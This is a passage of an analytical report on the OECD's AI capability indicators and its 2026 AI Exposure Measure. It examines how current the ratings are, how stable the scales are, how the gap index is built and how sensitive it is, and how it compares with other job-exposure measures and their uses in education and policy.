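The rating for robotic intelligence is harder to judge. The OECD named delivery robots and industrial automation as the most advanced systems and rated them at level 2. But by November 2024 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The OECD lists driving in varied and changing surroundings as a typical level 5 task. Waymo's cars kept to areas that the company had mapped in detail, so a level 5 rating would have been far too high, but they met a large part of level 3 by dealing with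 traffic, changing light and unfamiliar objects every day.

Published claims that the 2025 ratings are too low are hard to find. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, expected that the OECD "will underestimate what AI can do", but he was commenting on an earlier report from the project. The OECD's technical report addresses initial feedback from computer scientists and policymakers, so some objections may have reached the project privately.

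The main published defence of the ratings comes from the OECD's own team. In the June 2025 post, the OECD calls the beta ratings informative enough for pilot studies and says AI is "still well behind humans across all scales". It also says the ratings need to reflect 2025 systems, and leaves o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models that were already public, to the next edition.

### What became of the promised updates

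In June 2025 the OECD set out a programme for keeping the indicators current. The table shows how much of it has visibly happened.

| Plan | Date the OECD gave | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First update of the ratings | Early 2026 | No sign of one; the indicators were still in beta in September |
| Repository of tests | None | Open for contributions; contents unclear |
| First study of likely breakthroughs | 2026 | Unclear |
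| Monthly expert panel | Recruitment in 2025, launch in 2026 | Unclear |
| Workshop on new tests | 2026 | Unclear |
| Development of new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |

The most recent evidence about the ratings is a report dated 8 September 2026 by Marietta Karamanli, a French member of parliament, for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) describes the indicators as "currently published in beta form". Karamanli had met OECD officials several times, but the ones she names worked in other departments, so she could have missed a minor update. The OECD's project page also announced no new ratings in mid-2026, when its newest publication was the AI Exposure Measure from May.

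The delay matters more because *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which is based on the nine indicators, compares occupations with "current" AI capabilities. It is unclear whether the OECD updated the ratings first. If it didn't, the "current" capabilities were those of 18 months earlier.

The repository is meant to collect validated tests and link them to the nine scales and their levels. The OECD invites researchers to contribute, but someone still has to decide what the results mean for each rating. For the study of breakthroughs, the OECD planned to have expert groups read the field's main research plans and judge which missing abilities AI might soon acquire. This would be useful to a ministry, especially since the experts who rated PIAAC in 2021 were better at forecasting AI's abilities than at agreeing on its current ones.

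The delay may be partly because the OECD made most of these steps depend on first refining the beta version. It had to settle the overlaps, the human baselines and the treatment of hallucination before publishing a new rating. The OECD could have more quickly published a short note every few months on which of the existing demands new models had met.

The International AI Safety Report, a yearly survey of the evidence by another group of experts, adopted roughly that solution by adding shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The report is backed by 30 countries and the OECD itself. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the report's writers in Transformer, explains why they added the updates. Reasoning models were new when the 2025 report came out, and within the year millions of people were using them daily.

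The OECD could partly automate its updates for the lower levels, where many tests have definite answers, but this would be risky at the higher levels. *EuroExec* had people and AI models judge the same answers and found that the AI judges could not replace the human ones. For example, GPT-5.5 received an average of 58% of the checklist points from human judges and 51% from AI judges.

### Whether the scale itself stays stable

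Outdated ratings matter less if the scale is sound, because anyone can then compare new systems with its old descriptions. The OECD argues that the scale is sound because human abilities change little.

The OECD's argument still holds for some descriptions. Unloading a dishwasher, or noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out, means the same in 2026 as in 2024. The language scale has held up less well because much of it describes how engineers build AI. Level 1 is keyword matching with hand-written rules, and the higher levels differ partly in how many collections of text a system draws on and how its developers update it. None of this is based on a human ability, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

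Prunty and colleagues, who include Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, argue that expert judgements of AI go out of date with each new model, whereas the demands of a job change slowly. They therefore asked 410 employees in six fields what their work requires, and separately estimated the abilities of six AI systems from test results, so either set of findings can be updated without redoing the other. The OECD's level descriptions could likewise serve as a slow-changing account of what tasks demand, if test results supplied more of the ratings.

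The human side of the comparison isn't entirely fixed either. Romero and colleagues, several of whom have Cambridge posts, point out that "human level" depends on which people took the test, and these are often students or online workers. They would define the level of a question by how many people in the whole world could answer it:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and *B* is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If *B* is 10, a thousandth as many people succeed three levels up. If it is 5, the figure is one in 125. Romero and colleagues estimate *B* separately for each ability, so that a level means the same thing on every scale. The OECD's levels lack such a common unit.

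Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers had a language model extrapolate from groups with known results, including students who took PISA. The best version made only small errors when they checked it on groups within the data. That is encouraging, but it can't show that the estimates are right for untested populations. Even a perfect estimate would go out of date if people lose skills as they come to rely on AI, as Hernández-Orallo expects, because *p* would fall and the same question would move up the scale.

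The OECD could address this by stating which people each level refers to, and in which year. When it rewrites a level, it should also rate new systems against the old wording at least once. Otherwise a higher rating in the next edition could mean either that AI has improved or that the OECD has redefined the levels.

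## How are the indicators used to judge the effect of AI on jobs and schooling?

The OECD's main attempt to apply the indicators to work is the AI Exposure Measure of 26 May 2026, which compares AI's level on the nine scales with the levels that about 900 occupations require. It is meant to assess how AI may affect work, skills and education over the next 5 to 10 years, according to *The OECD AI exposure measure*. The measure rates clerical jobs as by far the most exposed, and this result would hold under most corrections to the AI ratings. The order of the other occupations is less certain. On schooling, the OECD has so far offered a way to organise the discussion but few firm conclusions.

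### From job descriptions to one number

The starting point is O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks, working conditions and human abilities involved in each occupation. In its June 2025 report, the OECD planned to have people who know a job well judge which level of each scale the work requires, for a representative sample of occupations and tasks. It would then use AI-based techniques and statistical inference to extend their judgements to the rest of O*NET and to its European counterpart, ESCO, and calculate the gap between each required level and AI's level. It is unclear how closely the 2026 measure followed this plan, and in particular how many of the required levels came from people.

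Job experts rate the jobs and AI experts rate the AI. This avoids the main weakness that Révai and colleagues saw in Frey and Osborne's study, which needed people who knew both jobs and AI. But the job experts still have to apply scales that mostly describe AI systems. A bookkeeper may know what bookkeeping involves but not know whether it requires level 2 or level 3 metacognition.

The result for each occupation is its score on the AI Capability Gap Index. The formula that best fits the published scores is

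*G* = Σ max(0, *R<sub>i</sub>* − *A<sub>i</sub>*)

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the level the occupation requires on scale *i*, *A<sub>i</sub>* is AI's level on that scale, and the sum runs over all nine scales. A low score means high exposure.

This formula is an inference, but the scores rule out the obvious alternatives. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, an article for Canadian financial advisers, gives 6.4 as the highest score of any occupational group. Because AI is at level 2 or 3 on every scale, no single shortfall can exceed 3, so 6.4 can't be an average. Digital Watch also calls the result a "total gap index". Several clerical jobs score at or near zero, which suggests that a surplus on one scale doesn't offset a shortfall on another. If it did, many simple jobs would score well below zero. The OECD may still give some scales more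 weight than others.

The AI ratings are probably still those of November 2024. The table applies them to two invented jobs.

| Scale | AI's level | Financial analyst needs | Shortfall | Warehouse worker needs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Creativity | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
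| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vision | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | | 3 |

The two jobs get the same score for different reasons. Adding the shortfalls treats a missing level of metacognition as equal to a missing level of manipulation, although the scales have no common unit. It also hides bottlenecks. A warehouse still needs a person if the machine can't pick up the goods, however well it does everything else. The separate shortfalls are therefore more useful than the total to anyone planning retraining. The OECD stresses that some occupations are exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems, and others to robots and machine vision.

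Even a score of zero doesn't show that AI could do the job. In 2025 the OECD wrote that full automation would be possible where AI has all the required capabilities. But no single system earned all nine ratings, so someone would first have to combine several systems into one that works.

### How far the ranking depends on the ratings

According to Wealth Professional, billing clerks, word processors, file clerks, data entry keyers, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks all score at or near zero. The least exposed occupations include chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists, judges and anaesthetists. The table gives the reported scores for seven groups of occupations. The last column shows how low each score could fall if AI rose by one level on a single scale, assuming all scales count equally.

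| Group | Score | Lowest possible score after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | 0 |
| Production | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Education | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 | 5.4 |

If the OECD raised one of its AI ratings by one level, an occupation's score would fall by at most one point, and only if the occupation needs more than AI previously offered. Office work would remain the most exposed group whichever rating rose, because no other group could fall below 1.0. Legal, education and social work would still score far above the first four groups.

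The order in between could easily change, as a difference of one level could determine whether salespeople or factory workers appear more exposed. If AI's language rating rose to level 4, sales could fall as low as 1.6, while production would probably stay near 2.0 because few factory jobs need level 4 language. If its manipulation rating rose to level 3, production would fall and sales would hardly change.

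Larger changes to the ratings have a larger effect on the scores. Suppose AI is now one level higher on language, problem solving and metacognition, the three abilities whose ratings look most out of date. The hypothetical analyst's score then drops from 3 to 0, while the warehouse worker's stays at 3.

The OECD seems to have tested something similar. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rise by one level, exposure spreads to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The article treats this as a possible future, but language models have improved so much since 2024 that it may describe the present better than the main results do.

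The gap between AI and a job's requirements depends as much on the required levels as on the AI ratings. As an illustration, the OECD took one task from O*NET's description of teachers, adapting lessons and materials to students' differing needs and interests. It judged that this requires level 5 for language, 4 for problem solving and 5 for social interaction. AI is rated 3, 2 and 2 on these scales, so the shortfalls are 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 7. That is more than the 5.8 reported for education on all nine scales together. The group's average may be lower because it includes less demanding jobs, or because an occupation's overall requirement is lower than that of its hardest task. The OECD may also have revised the teaching levels, which it called tentative.

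The required levels probably needed revising. The OECD describes level 5 on the language and social scales as beyond any person, so no teacher could meet the requirements for the task. If both were set at level 4, the total would fall from 7 to 5 without any change in AI.

The example also counts some of the same difficulty twice. The OECD gives the need to communicate sensitively with different learners as a reason for the high levels on both language and social interaction. Work with people may look safer than it is because several scales include dealing with people. This could partly explain why social work has the highest score.

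### Comparison with other exposure measures

Most other indices work from the tasks that make up a job. EIG (2025), a US think tank, explains that workers are more exposed when AI can perform more of their occupation's tasks. Anthropic (2026) combines three sources: O*NET's tasks for around 800 occupations, an estimate of whether a language model could in theory help with each task, and usage records from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of what people do with its Claude models.

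In February 2026, the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, reviewed such measures in *Workers' exposure to AI* and reported that results vary widely with the method. Older measures of automation mostly pointed to low-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while recent ones based on AI's capabilities give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

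The OECD's new measure ranks jobs more like the older indices than the recent ones. It matches the recent indices on administrative work, but puts factory and kitchen jobs among the most exposed and chief executives among the least. This is a likely result of adding up AI's shortfalls across the scales. Routine jobs require low levels on most scales, so AI has few shortfalls, while for a senior job it can fall short on almost every scale even if it could do many of the tasks.

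Legal work shows the difference between task-based indexes and the OECD's measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists legal services among the areas where the Bureau expects AI to change employment most, while the OECD's measure ranks lawyers among the best protected. Suppose AI can draft contracts and search case law, which take up most of a junior lawyer's week, but can't question a witness. A task-based index will rate the job as highly exposed, and the OECD's measure will not. The OECD's measure is more useful for judging whether AI can replace a lawyer, but a task-based index is more useful for estimating how many junior lawyers a firm will hire.

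The clearest advantage of the OECD's indicators is that they include physical abilities. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the government's official employment projections, combined five other sources into a ranking. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), most of the five deal only with language and leave out even image and video generation. The three theoretical sources also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The OECD's ratings are old too, but fairly recent by comparison.

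Usage data avoid the need to guess what AI can do, but they reflect people's habits as well as AI's abilities. A task may be missing from Claude's records because Claude can't do it, because employers forbid it, or because people in that occupation use another product. The BLS warns that its usage sources, which cover Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, may lean towards early adopters. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) adds that measures based on chat records tend to assign conversations to generic activities found in many occupations. For example, a request for help with an email could come from a nurse or an estate agent.

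Any index that gives each occupation a single score has another limitation. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) argue in *Global Automation Atlas* that fixed scores make it hard to compare countries, because the same technology affects work differently in different places. They rate tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The OECD's required levels start from American job descriptions, which may fit jobs in other member countries, such as Mexico and Japan, less well. The OECD has said that country-level work may follow.

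### Checks against jobs and wages

An exposure index could describe AI accurately and still be useless for predicting what happens to workers. Nobody seems to have checked the OECD's measure against employment data, which is understandable because the measure is six months old. Wealth Professional mentions that demand for bookkeepers has fallen, as the measure would suggest, but bookkeeping software could explain the fall just as well.

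Researchers have made more use of the rival measures. Bick and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of US workers how they use generative AI, and compared the answers with existing exposure scores. The scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. In most occupations and tasks where AI was used, fewer than half of workers used it. No index of this kind can capture that variation, because it gives everyone in an occupation the same score.

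In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, tested the Anthropic Economic Index against wages and employment in 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared occupations with high and low scores before and after AI chatbots spread, so that lasting differences between occupations and changes affecting all of them would cancel out. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the high-scoring occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment.

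They interpret this as companies using AI to hold down pay instead of cutting staff. That is doubtful, because the decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. If AI use were the cause, one would expect some effect on well-paid office workers, who do much of the work that chatbots can help with. Something else may have slowed wages in low-paid jobs at the same time.

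The OECD has also surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries. The results, reported in *The employment impact of AI* in December 2026, don't indicate widespread job losses from AI. Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff. The risk appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and for those at large employers. An index that gives a trainee and a manager in the same occupation the same score would not show the difference between early-career and other workers.

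Employment can also grow in jobs that are highly exposed to AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that the BLS puts customer service representatives and web developers in the same top category of exposure. Yet between 2025 and 2035, the agency projects that employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers. It projects a 26% fall for data entry keyers, one of the jobs with almost no gap on the OECD's index, but attributes this partly to older technology such as software that reads scanned text. So even if that projection proves right, it would be weak evidence that the index had correctly measured the effect of AI.

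The indicators do not measure what happens after AI becomes able to do a task. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may still want a human, that institutions may need someone to be accountable, and that lower prices may increase demand enough to create jobs. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but the argument is sound, and the OECD likewise presents its index as a measure of potential exposure. A ministry would have to combine the index with information about demand, regulation and costs before using it to forecast unemployment.

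### Teaching and curricula

In its 2025 report, the OECD says AI could transform education by taking over part of what teachers do or by changing what students need to learn.

The same gap analysis applies to teachers. If AI can reliably explain material and give feedback, teachers might spend more of their time mentoring, motivating students and handling difficult relationships. To decide this, the OECD proposes using the ratings alongside discussions of individual tasks with people from the profession. They would consider whether society wants AI to do a task, whether a suitable system exists or is on the way, and how people would have to adjust to working with it. Their answers would go into vignettes, which are short descriptions of how a job might look in future. Teachers, training providers and AI experts would then check the vignettes.

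The report's sample vignette shows how easily such a description can stop matching the scales. It describes AI at level 3, the midpoint of the problem-solving scale, during an epidemic. The AI discovers the outbreak by analysing scattered data, runs experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a treatment. But noticing a problem that nobody has described is a level 4 ability, so an official who read the vignette would expect too much from a level 3 system. The OECD adapted the story from a 2019 plan for AI research, which may be why it doesn't quite fit.

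For curricula, the OECD suggests asking which learning goals to keep, which to revise or remove, and which to add. It notes that AI already outperforms students on many school assessments, including PISA, so some goals may become less relevant while others, such as creativity or ethical judgement, may matter more. The indicators give little support for the creativity example, since AI is rated as highly for creativity as for anything else, and they have no separate scale for ethical judgement.

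AI's abilities alone also don't determine what children should learn. Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, but children still learn it, partly because they need it for algebra and to notice when an answer is absurd. Writing is a harder case, and an OECD working paper from November 2025 includes a case study on it. A language model can produce a competent school essay, but many students work out what they think by writing the essay. AI's level on the language scale is therefore not enough to decide whether a school should teach less writing.

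The exposure measure is also limited because it extends to 2036 at the latest, which is too soon for children starting school now. It is better suited to vocational courses and adult retraining, whose students will enter the job market within a few years. The OECD accepts that the indicators can't be used to answer questions of value and says they can only show where major change is technically feasible.

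### Citations and decisions by public bodies

There seems to be no public record of a government changing a curriculum, a training budget or a law because of the indicators or the exposure measure. Several public bodies have mentioned the work, and one helped fund it, but this is much weaker evidence of influence. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform summarised the technical report, including an "AI Catch-Up Index" that linked the scales to occupations before the 2026 measure appeared. Malta's digital authority, the MDIA, carries the same summary on its skills website. Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, NRAT (2026), announced the exposure measure in July. The European Union also helped pay for the technical report, as the OECD acknowledges in it.

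Public bodies have made more use of other exposure measures. California's Employment Development Department is working to combine the state's employment data with measures like the new categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to monitor changes in the labour market. The BLS has used exposure scores in preparing its national projections.

| Body | What it did | Measure | Kind of use |
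|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Skills and Jobs Platform | Summarised the technical report | OECD indicators | Citation |
| MDIA | Carried the same summary | OECD indicators | Citation |
| NRAT | Announced the paper | OECD exposure measure | Citation |
| EDD | Is combining exposure measures with state employment data | BLS categories and similar measures | Monitoring in preparation |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Identified occupations that AI was likely to affect | Two academic indices | Part of official projections |

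The OECD's measure can't be among the five sources behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) categories, because its AI ratings are too recent. For its projections, the BLS first used scores that Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021, and later added newer scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.

BLS staff use estimates of exposure to AI to choose which tasks and occupations to research first. They then consult studies and interview experts, and generally adjust a projection only where they find convincing evidence that AI will change employment. A ministry could likewise use the OECD's measure to decide which occupations to examine more closely. Errors of a level or so in the ratings would then do much less harm than if the ministry set the number of training places directly from the scores.
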